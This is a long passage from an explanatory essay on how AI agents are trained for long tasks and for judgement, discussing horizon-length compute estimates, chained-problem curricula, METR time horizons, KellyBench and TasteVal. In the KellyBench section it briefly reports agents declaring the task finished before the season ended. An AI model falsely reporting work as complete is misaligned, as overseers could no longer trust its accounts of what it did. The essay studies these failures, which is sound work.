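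Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 billion parameters, $10^{11}$ operations per second and an effective horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With her values of $K = 1{,}700$ and $α = 0.8$, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which she priced at $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the same model would cost about $60,000.

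For transformative AI, she thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and she called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. The median estimates ranged from $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ operations depending on the horizon. She argued that the horizon might be long because such a system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need equally long trials to tell which of two similar models learned better.

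Cotra also gave reasons why the effective horizon could be much shorter than the task. People can reward a step that they expect to help later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long decision may consist of short pieces of reasoning that a model can practise separately. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones. The part of a task that depends on distant consequences may be simple to learn and so need few examples. If 999 out of 1,000 data points concern skills with a horizon of one step, and one concerns a choice whose result appears after 10,000 steps, the average horizon is about 11 steps. Her real example was OpenAI's Dota 2 system, which played matches of about 20 minutes well with a training horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat skills made up for weaker long-term strategy.

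Later experiments suggested that the number of samples required grows more slowly with the horizon than her formula implies. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, which discusses the results of *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), describes this number as the sum of a part fixed by the task and a part proportional to the horizon. If the fixed part is 1 million samples and the other is 1,000 per step of horizon, lengthening the horizon from 100 steps to 10,000 raises the requirement from 1.1 million to 11 million, a factor of ten instead of a hundred. The experiments left out the effect of rarer rewards, which would raise the requirement further. They also varied the horizon only in a toy environment based on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, so the result may not carry over to language agents.

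Cotra's forecast put the arrival of such AI around the 2050s, which now looks too late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, but later estimates put the figure at 3. The horizon affected the date much less, because her very short and very long horizons roughly cancelled out, and using only the hours-to-days estimate would barely have changed the result. The forecast's error is therefore not evidence against her assumption that compute grows with the effective horizon.

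## Training on short tasks to get performance on long ones

Developers could avoid most of these costs if training on short tasks prepared a model for long ones. Experimental results so far are mixed. Training on short tasks can make each step more reliable, which allows a model to complete longer tasks. But long tasks also require skills that short ones hardly exercise, such as dividing effort among several problems or finding the relevant fact among many earlier results.

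### Training on the parts of a long task

In 2025 Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter Interconnects that companies were already training agents on parts of long tasks. His main example was OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, writes reports and generates millions of tokens per query. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it had trained the agent on real tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the same methods as for its reasoning model o1. Lambert noticed that OpenAI presented these skills as a bridge to harder problems but did not mention training on those problems. He concluded that reinforcement learning made models more robust at the individual tasks within a longer job, and that the rest of their ability to complete the job came from prompting and longer running times. He thought that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were probably trained similarly.

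This was an inference from a few sentences. Later technical reports describe training on whole agent tasks of moderate length, such as the software tasks used to train GLM-5. But a software repair is only part of a larger project, so Lambert's description could still be right for projects that take days.

Lambert was mildly pessimistic about training on much longer episodes with a single score at the end. He compared it to complex robotics, where the leading methods do not learn the task end to end. He also gave a reason for optimism, which was that researchers once expected mathematics and code to require process rewards, but simpler training on outcomes worked better.

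### How reliable steps lengthen a task

The argument for short training tasks starts from the compounding formula described earlier. When the reliability per step, $q$, is close to 1, the number of steps at which success falls to 50% is approximately

$$H_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-q},$$

so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Improvement, in percentage points | Steps at a 50% success rate |
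|---|---|---|
| 98% | – | 34 |
| 99% | 1 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 138 |
| 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 |

Models' gains on single-step tests seem to be shrinking, even as the length of task they can complete keeps doubling. Sinha and colleagues call this the illusion of diminishing returns. This pattern also fits the Sudoku experiments of Kim and colleagues, in which models solved longer puzzles than any they had trained on.

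If models failed long tasks only because per-step errors compound, there would be little reason to train on long tasks. At 99% accuracy, a pass-or-fail score on a single step provides 0.08 bits of information on average. Scoring 69 steps separately provides about 5.6 bits, while one score for a 69-step task provides at most 1 bit for the same number of tokens. When a program can check the steps separately, long tasks are worth training on only if they exercise something that single steps do not.

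### Chains of short problems

Two groups of researchers looked for such a difference by chaining ordinary math problems together, so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In an example from *h1*, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much, or $100. She has half the money and gets $15 from her parents and twice that from her grandparents, so she needs another $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter James writes to each of two friends twice a week, for a total of 1,040 pages a year. The model sees all three problems at once, and training scores only the last answer.

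The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on chains of school math problems from GSM8K. Their curriculum lengthened the chains in stages, with 200 updates on single problems, 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. For comparison, they used the same compute to train only on single problems or only on chains of five. The table shows the percentage of test chains each model solved, next to the percentage expected from compounding the original model's accuracy on single problems.

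| Problems in the chain | Predicted | Original model | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of five | Trained with the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 56.7 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |

The original model does far worse on chains than compounding predicts, and training on single problems hardly helps. To describe the shortfall, *h1* adds a second factor to the formula:

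$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the chance that everything is still correct after problem $j$, $p$ is the accuracy on single problems, and $\sigma_j$ is the reliability of whatever else the model needs at that depth, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The table implies that $\sigma_2$ was 0.51 for the original model, 0.49 after training on single problems, and 0.79 after the curriculum, so nearly all of the curriculum's improvement on chains of two came from $\sigma_2$.

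The shortfall could also arise because chaining can change the numbers in the later problems, and a model may be less accurate on a problem with unfamiliar numbers. *R-HORIZON* (2025) avoids this by adding a constant to each answer to restore the next problem's original number. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem originally contained a 7, the chain tells the model to subtract 5. Accuracy still fell faster than compounding predicts. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87% of single problems from the AIME 2025 contest but only 25% of chains of five, compared with a predicted 51%. The shortfall varied between contests, though. Qwen3-235B solved 69% of chains of five from the 2024 contest, close to the predicted 72%, but only 29% of those from 2025, where the prediction was 67%.

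As chains grew longer, most of the additional mistakes occurred within individual problems. Mistakes in carrying a number from one problem to the next remained fairly rare, which suggests that losing track of earlier answers was not the main difficulty. Models also tended to stop after answering only some of the problems. They divided their reasoning poorly among the problems, and when they checked their work, they often checked only the current one. A model that always trains on one problem at a time gets little practice at dividing its effort among several.

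Training on chains supplied some of that practice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on single problems, chains of two or chains of four, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. These are its average scores:

| Training data | Single problems | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.4 | 20.1 |
| Single problems | 74.3 | 21.3 |
| Chains of two | 76.1 | 36.5 |
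| Chains of four | 73.7 | 43.2 |

The clearest result comes from chains of eight problems, which were longer than any in the training data. After training on single problems, the model solved 96% of the single problems in this set. At that rate it should have solved about 70% of the chains of eight, but it solved only 8%. Training on chains of four transferred much better, and the model then solved 51% of the chains of eight.

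### Why the lengthening schedule matters

In *h1*, training only on chains of five failed because the model almost never solved one. Starting with shorter chains raised the success rate on longer ones before training on those began. Success on chains of four had risen from 6.7% to 15.6% by the end of the stage with chains of three, and success on chains of five had risen from 3.6% to 9.2% by the end of the stage with chains of four. If every chain of five had the same success rate, that second rise would have increased the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success from 25% to 54%. Training on a random mixture of all five lengths left the model worse at chains than before.

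The theorem in *h1* describes the same advantage for long tasks. When the only score comes after step $h$, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to $N s_h$, where $N$ is the number of episodes and $s_h$ is the chance of getting all $h$ steps right. Because $s_H$ is exponentially small at first, direct training on all $H$ steps needs the exponentially large batch mentioned earlier. The curriculum moves on from a step only when the model gets it right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, chosen so that

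$$(1-\varepsilon)^H \ge c,$$

where $c$ is the success rate wanted on the whole task. For a long task, $\varepsilon$ is about $\ln(1/c)/H$.

At every stage, at least a fraction $c$ of the episodes then reach the new step with every earlier step correct, no matter how late the new step comes. Failures become scarce instead, because a model that has nearly mastered the new step fails there in only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its attempts. The batch has to grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, and therefore to $H$, to contain enough failures to learn from.

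Suppose the model starts with 90% accuracy per step and the target is a 50% success rate. Ignoring constant factors, direct training on 100 steps needs about 38,000 episodes per update, and the curriculum needs about 140. With 200 steps, direct training needs 1.4 billion and the curriculum about 290. By the same theorem, rewarding every correct step has the same advantage as the curriculum.

These numbers depend on the favourable assumptions that each depth has its own parameters in addition to a shared set, that the model doesn't forget earlier steps, and that the gradient doesn't vanish too quickly as a step approaches perfect reliability. The curriculum makes long episodes useful by the time training reaches them, but it doesn't replace them, because it still ends with training at the full length.

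Evidence for transfer beyond the longest training chains is weaker in this experiment than in *R-HORIZON*. Success on chains of six rose from zero to 3.5%, and on chains of eight from zero to 2.2%. The curriculum also helped with some harder problems that were not chains. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K, and accuracy on a set of logic puzzles doubled to 47%. Accuracy on geometry problems fell slightly.

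A further experiment compared training sets of equal size with different shares of short and long chains. Training on somewhat more short chains than long ones gave about the same performance as training on an even split, but took more tokens. A developer who finds long tasks expensive to build can therefore use fewer of them and train on more tokens instead.

Unlike in real projects, the prompt for these chains lists the problems in order, so the model never has to decide what to do next or formulate a problem itself.

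### Extending the time limit

A trainer can stop each attempt early when a task has no ready-made short version and chaining does not help. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *KLong* to train an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, and a language model grades the result against a detailed rubric. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which the researchers considered infeasible for reinforcement learning.

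They first trained a 106-billion-parameter model to imitate thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The attempts were too long for the model's context, so they split each one into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the paper at the start of every piece. This training raised the average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of such tasks, from 38.6 to 55.9, and the average number of turns from 115 to 733. They then used reinforcement learning in stages, with a longer time limit at each stage. When time ran out, the judge graded whatever code the agent had written. This raised the score to 62.6, compared with 69.8 for Claude.

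Cutting episodes from 12 hours to two, a limit Liu and colleagues give as an example, raises the number of updates possible in 90 days from 180 to 1,080 if each update waits for new episodes. The method depends on a grader that gives partial credit for unfinished work, because a pass-or-fail test of the finished reproduction would fail nearly every shortened attempt. The shorter limit may also favour agents that produce something quickly over agents that spend the first two hours on a sound design.

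In *KLong*, imitating a stronger model's complete long attempts accounted for 17 of the 24 points gained. The paper is therefore good evidence that a trainer can shorten the reinforcement learning stage, but not that a model can learn long tasks without long examples.

### Learning what to put in a summary

Agents on long tasks also have to summarise their history when the context fills up. In principle, good summaries turn one long task into a series of short ones, each starting from notes. If the multi-day project takes 10 million tokens and the context holds 200,000, the agent writes about 50 summaries. If each has a 1% chance of losing something essential, the chance that all 50 keep everything essential is 61%.

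Taylor and Taylor propose using reinforcement learning to teach the agent to write summaries while it learns the task. The summaries are part of the episode, so training on the final score makes summaries like those in successful attempts more likely, as it does for other actions. The related-work section of *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* describes two recent methods that are similar. CompactionRL trains the agent on the task and the summaries jointly, and Memory-as-Action trains the agent to edit its own context. Credit assignment remains a problem with learned summaries, because an omission may cause trouble only many turns later.

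The same paper's experiments indicate how much an ideal summary could help. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on four-step workflows, failed on most longer ones when it was shown the contents of every table that earlier steps had produced. When it was shown only the tables needed for the next step, it completed all 20 of the eight-step workflows and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step ones. So the model could choose the right action, but not reliably when the relevant table was surrounded by others. The test favors the model, because the evaluator used the correct next step to decide which tables to show. An agent writing its own summary would have to decide what to keep without knowing that step.

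Training with a reduced view can also leave a model unable to work with the full one. In all three repetitions, models trained on sixteen-step workflows with only the relevant tables visible completed all 50 test workflows in that view and none when they could see everything. An agent trained with very good summaries might similarly fail when a summary includes too much.

Training on full-length examples was a more direct remedy. The researchers trained the small model on 800 example actions, either from 200 four-step workflows or from 50 sixteen-step ones. With all tables visible, the version trained on four-step workflows completed none of the 20 sixteen-step test workflows, while the version trained on sixteen-step workflows completed 17. The longer examples contained more text, so the two versions were not trained on equal numbers of tokens. A 27-billion-parameter model completed 16 of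 the 20 without any training on these workflows, so the failure to transfer may be much less severe in the largest models.

### When longer training episodes hurt

Longer training material does not always improve an agent. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate about 59,000 command-line sessions by a stronger model. They varied only how much of each session they kept, then gave each resulting model eight attempts at every Terminal-Bench task.

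| Tokens kept per session | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10 hours | 78 | 24 |
| 8,192 | 22 hours | 97 | 25 |
| 12,288 | 35 hours | 111 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 51 hours | 110 | 26 |

The totals in the last two rows are nearly equal, but results on some individual tasks changed a lot. The longest sessions improved results on 11 tasks, worsened them on 13 and made no difference on 10. Many of these changes were only one or two attempts and could be chance, but some were larger. Successes at repairing an old Fortran build rose from three in eight attempts to seven. In that task, the build has to fail before the agent can fix it, and the later parts of the sessions show how to recover from failures. Successes on a task involving a Git workflow fell from seven to three.

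The agents trained on the longest sessions sometimes kept working when they should have stopped. On a web-scraping task, they often had a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue and broke the script while trying to fix it. The agent trained on 8,192 tokens solved this task every time, while the one trained on 16,384 solved it in five of eight attempts.

Dang and colleagues also found that a lengthening schedule helped. They trained a model on the first 8,192 tokens of all sessions, then on 16,384 tokens of the longer ones. This produced 123 successful attempts, compared with 110 when they trained on the full length from the start. They emphasise a refinement that keeps only the continuations to which the model already assigns the highest probability. Keeping the top three-quarters raised the count to 126. Most of the gain therefore came from the schedule, although the two-stage models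 also made additional passes over the long sessions.

Both this study and the workflow study used supervised training, so sparse rewards and noisy policy gradients can't explain their results. The results are evidence about what models learn from examples of different lengths. Reinforcement learning would add further difficulties.

### Time horizons and the length of training episodes

The largest models now complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had METR time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

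Success rates on companies' own work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for serving models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

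The October figures suggest that agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's longest time horizon. The gap is wider at an 80% success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach that rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times as long. He attributes the difference largely to the messiness of real work. The human times also differ, because METR timed people who knew the field but had no experience with the particular task, according to its original description of the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Someone who already knows the code would finish sooner, so the same task would count as shorter inside a company.

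Both sets of figures measure the time a person would need, so they don't show how long the training episodes were. If a model uses 500,000 tokens to complete a task that would take a person 27 hours, at 50 tokens per second it generates them in less than three hours. An episode of that size is within the range already published for agent training. Another model might need 20 times as many tokens for the same task.

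Different kinds of training could also produce the same time horizon. If every step is equally likely to fail, extending the horizon from one hour to 27 requires a failure rate 27 times lower, for instance 0.037% per step instead of 1%. Better pretraining and practice on short tasks might achieve that, and so might longer episodes or better summaries. Time horizons are growing faster than the fivefold annual growth in episode length that Mechanize estimated in 2025, which is weak evidence that longer episodes are not the only cause. But models may also be using fewer tokens for each hour of human work, which would also explain the gap.

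A direct test would train copies of one large model with equal compute on episodes of different lengths and compare their time horizons. The experiments with chained mathematics problems come closest, but they used models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and tasks that take a person minutes or hours, not days.

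## How far trial and error can teach judgement

METR's tasks and the chained mathematics problems have answers that somebody can check soon after the work ends, but many important decisions don't. Judgement here means choosing well when nobody can tell until much later how good the choice was.

Choosing a research problem to spend two years on takes judgement, which researchers call research taste. The experiments along the way give some evidence of whether the choice was good, but the answer may become clear only years later, when other people build on the results or ignore them. A founder makes hundreds of decisions about what to build, whom to hire and when to give up, and the company's eventual success or failure is a single measure of them all.

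### The pessimistic argument

Policy-gradient training needs many scored attempts at a task. The case against teaching judgement this way rests on five premises:

1. The result arrives years after the decision.
2. Only a few attempts are possible.
3. Nobody can return the world to its earlier state and try the other option.
4. Luck affects the result as well as skill.
5. Substitutes that a program can check today, such as benchmark scores, reward something else.

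The fewer attempts people make, the more luck obscures the effect of their judgement. Suppose better judgement raises a new company's chance of success from 10% to 15%. It would take about 350 companies run with each kind of judgement for the expected difference in success rates to reach two standard errors. If each company takes five years to succeed or fail, no founder could run enough of them in a lifetime to learn from results alone which kind of judgement is better.

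The premise about delay is the weakest, because the results of old decisions are already on record. A trainer can put a model in the position of somebody deciding in 2010 and immediately score its choice by what had happened by 2020. But the record covers only the option somebody took. If a laboratory dropped a line of research in 2010, nobody knows what it would have found by continuing. As in the example of the crashed service, the record may not even show whether a decision helped or hurt.

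Betting on sport avoids this problem. The result of a football match determines what every bet on it would have paid, as long as the stakes are too small to move the odds. Trainers can therefore replay a real season many times and score decisions that nobody made at the time.

### A season of betting

KellyBench, the football-betting test mentioned earlier, is a replay of this kind. In the version that Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, describe, an agent starts the 2023–24 English Premier League season with a sum of money, statistics from earlier seasons and a computer for building forecasting models. On each of 120 matchdays it sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, places at least one bet, and then receives the results and new player statistics. Its reward for matchday $t$ is

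$$r_t = \log \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t},$$

where $W_t$ is the money it had at the start of that day. The rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth over initial wealth, so the feedback is prompt and exact.

The difficulty is in estimating probabilities and deciding how far to trust the estimates. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of one's money to stake for the fastest long-run growth. For a bet that wins with probability $p$ and pays $r$ times the stake, that share is

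$$f^* = \frac{rp - (1-p)}{r}.$$

Suppose a bet at even odds wins 55% of the time. The best stake is 10% of the agent's money, which then grows by about 0.5% per bet. An agent that overestimates the chance by five percentage points, at 60%, stakes 20%, and its growth falls to roughly zero. Even an agent with the right estimate and stake would end a season of 120 such bets poorer about three times in ten because of bad luck.

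Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the season five times. The last column gives each model's average score on a 52-point rubric for grading the strategy instead of the result. People who had worked at quantitative betting funds helped write the rubric.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
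| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. That alone is weak evidence about judgement, because the odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% and many well-informed people also fail to beat them. Stronger evidence is that every model did worse on average than it could have done by betting almost nothing. The rules allowed penny bets, so an agent that recognised it had no advantage could have finished the season with nearly all its money. One GPT-5.4 run did switch to penny bets after concluding that it couldn't beat the market.

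Many of the failures had little to do with football. A Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for the Kelly stake, never managed to use it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. In eight runs the agent declared the task finished before the season ended. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly noticed that its forecasting model gave a newly promoted team implausibly good chances, but followed the forecast anyway. The average loss was 11% in runs where the agent kept adapting and 70% in runs where it never adapted. The stronger models also adapted more, so adapting doesn't explain the whole difference.

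The rubric is meant to separate skill from luck. Runs that scored between 11 and 18 points went bankrupt about 8% of the time, compared with about 55% for runs that scored five or fewer. Some of this difference is expected, because the rubric gives points for careful staking. Still, grading decisions as well as outcomes is one way to deal with luck, provided that experts know what a good decision looks like.

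KellyBench measures judgement that models bring from other training, so it does not show what they would learn from practising on it. Three older seasons, with 350 matchdays between them, are available for practice, but a model that replayed them thousands of times could memorise the scores. Models may also know the results before they start. One GPT-5.4 agent noted that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, then said it had to rely on its forecasting model instead. Training on profit would reward betting on the known result. Replaying past seasons therefore solves the problems of delay and resetting, but it lets models use hindsight.

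The results date from April 2026, and the leading models have changed several times since. A live season of fantasy football offers a newer comparison without hindsight, though the game is different. Players pick a team of real footballers and score points for how those footballers perform. The Reuters analysis *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) followed seven teams run on chatbots' instructions. They averaged 499 points over the first eight weeks of the 2026–27 season, compared with 502 for the average human player. The top 1,000 players averaged about 75 points more than the chatbots. The chatbots were as disciplined as the best players about transfers but chose worse captains, whose points count double. A specialised model had finished in the top 0.5% the season before. Eight weeks is a short time, but the chatbots' results look like those of an ordinary player.

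### Problems that only the world can set

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Football betting has decades of prices and results, but Reed argues that most work has left no comparable record.

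He starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. As evidence, he points to their uneven abilities and to the way companies build training environments one observed failure at a time. For most tasks, he says, the available text describes the work without recording how somebody did it. Software is the exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. Training on text about other jobs is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help where the relevant data do not exist.

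Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. AI researchers working in isolation couldn't tell whether a higher score on a simulated task meant more skill at the real one. Business decisions pose a more fundamental problem, which Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on how millions of people respond to it, and those responses don't exist until people encounter the product. Reed concludes that progress outside software will depend on putting AI to work in the economy and collecting the results.

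Reed's strongest point is about markets. KellyBench can replay a season because the agent's bets don't change the matches, whereas a new product changes what customers and competitors do. His claim about practice is weaker, because practice on one task does carry over to some others. Models trained on short Sudoku puzzles solved longer ones, and training on chains of four mathematics problems helped with chains of eight. One reader of the essay objected that generalisation might improve suddenly once training is varied enough, and that industries where deployment is easy could supply the variety. Reed calls his claim about companies' data partly a guess.

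His conclusion also weakens the premise that attempts are few. A person may start three or four companies in a lifetime, but copies of one model could run hundreds of small businesses at once, and all their results could train the next version. Running the 700 companies in the earlier example would then take five years instead of many careers. The developer would still have to wait five years and persuade its customers to share their data.

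If trial and error can teach judgement anywhere beyond software, choosing directions in AI research is a likely case, because AI developers can test ideas on their own machines and use the results themselves.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing pretraining data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run but writes no code. A second model, the same one in every run, carries out each experiment on a single H100 chip and reports back. A run ends after 40 hours of computation or 120 hours of elapsed time.

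Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and had at least two of them attempt each task under the same limits, with the same model writing the code. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computation the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation and the model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

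Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result relative to the expert's, regardless of the computation used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

The experts still did some things better. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. So the distinction between luck and skill, which matters so much over years, matters even in experiments that last hours.

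In the main tests, the models could get a reliable score for their work, usually within ten minutes. Research often provides no such score, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid how the results would be judged. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been told how their work would be judged, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who had not. The models built their own tests, and Opus 5.0 built better ones, often from public datasets chosen as likely to resemble the hidden data.

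TasteVal gives every participant the problem to solve, so it does not measure the choice of problem. Being good at choosing experiments may help with that choice, but how much depends on how well early results predict later ones. Suppose a researcher has ten possible directions, and a short experiment on each gives a score whose correlation with the direction's eventual value is ρ. If both are normally distributed, the direction with the best score will on average be

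$$\rho \times 1.54$$

standard deviations better than a random pick, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws. With ρ = 0.9 the gain is 1.4 standard deviations, and with ρ = 0.2 it is 0.3. Testing a thousand directions instead of ten raises the second figure only to 0.65. Faster experiments cannot make up for a score that says little about the long run.

In TasteVal, early scores are very informative about the final result because the visible test data come from the same source as the hidden data that decide it. Nobody has measured how well early results predict final ones for research directions whose value takes years to establish, and the correlation probably varies a great deal between fields. If ideas that succeed late tend to look bad at first, an efficient experimenter could even be at a disadvantage, since it would drop them sooner.

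### Narrow habits before general ones

Even with a good scoring method, training can teach a model the wrong way to score highly. Models that excel in programming contests still leave obvious faults in larger projects. One explanation is that a narrow habit, such as matching a problem to a familiar technique, appears far more often in a model's attempts than the general habit of considering which approach is best. Policy-gradient training reinforces what the model already does, so it strengthens the narrow habit sooner.

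Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 20% of its attempts and passes 60% of them. In one attempt in 1,000 it uses a careful method that passes 80% of the time, and in all other attempts it passes 10% of the time. The average score is 0.20, which gives the shortcut an advantage of +0.40 and the careful method +0.60. But the average push that training gives each method is its advantage multiplied by how often it occurs:

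$$0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.08 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.001 \times 0.60 = 0.0006.$$

Training reinforces the shortcut more than 130 times as strongly as the better, more careful method. If each method has its own parameter, by the time the shortcut makes up 99% of attempts, the careful method has dropped to about one in 4,000. With batches of 512 episodes, it would appear in about one update in eight. With unlimited training and no noise, the careful method would eventually overtake the shortcut, but a real run may end long before that.

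Longer tasks might help if the shortcut fails on them and the careful method works. They would have to come early in training, while the model still sometimes uses the careful method. This is a reason to mix in some long tasks before the short ones are exhausted, although nobody has shown that doing so teaches a habit as general as judgement.

### Creating abilities or selecting them

The same mechanism is behind a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds of attempts and only one had to succeed. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to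 produce solutions they could already find.

A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the original model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. With one attempt at each, it solves about one problem, but with 256 attempts at each, it solves about 92 at least once. If training raises the success rate to 90% on 80 of the problems and drops it to zero on the other 20, the new model solves about 72 with one attempt at each and at most 80 however many attempts it gets.

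Some replies questioned the measure because, with hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues reported that the trained models still outperformed the originals when the reasoning had to be right as well. Researchers at Nvidia argued that the training had been too short. After more than 2,000 updates on a broad mix of tasks, their small model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. Both sides may be right about their own experiments, since a short training run on familiar mathematics gives a model little opportunity to learn anything new.

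Training that only made a model's good answers more frequent, without adding new abilities, would still be valuable for judgement. A founder cannot start 256 companies and keep the best, as a mathematician can make 256 attempts at a problem and keep the one that checks out, so the quality of the first choice matters most. If a model proposes an excellent research direction once in a hundred tries, making that its usual proposal would be a large improvement. But this training needs a scoring method that rates the excellent proposal above the others.

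In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods. Stronger runs more often combined or modified known methods, while weaker ones mostly tuned existing recipes. None of the submissions contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the roughly 1,600 further experiments they checked from the best runs. But the experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the tasks seem not to have required any.

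### Learning more than the outcome

People learn judgement from more than outcomes. If one company in ten succeeds, learning that a particular company failed provides only 0.15 bits of information, but its founder may also have learned which customers had no use for the product, which hire was a mistake and how long a sale takes. Nearly all of that comes from what she saw while running the company, and she would have learned much of it even if the company had succeeded.

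Standard policy-gradient training adjusts only the model's own actions. In a simulated company, the customers' emails and the monthly accounts would influence the model's next action, but the model would not learn from them directly. A trainer could change that by having the model predict each reply before seeing it, as in pretraining. Its accuracy on each email would give immediate feedback on how well it understands its customers.

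Researchers can already test this kind of prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and had them predict each score. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess that repeats the last score and the limit set by random variation. An accurate forecaster can skip experiments whose results it can predict. Forecasting is also easy to practise, because each experiment gives a result within hours.

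Writing down predictions may also help within a single run. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often recorded numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

An agent can also learn during one long episode by reading its own records, without changing its parameters. The founder learns in a similar way, without needing a second company. KellyBench's results are discouraging, since its agents received new results 120 times and often made little use of them. The agent also loses what it learned when the episode ends, unless it saves the lesson in notes or a trainer puts it into the parameters.

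### Borrowing other people's judgement

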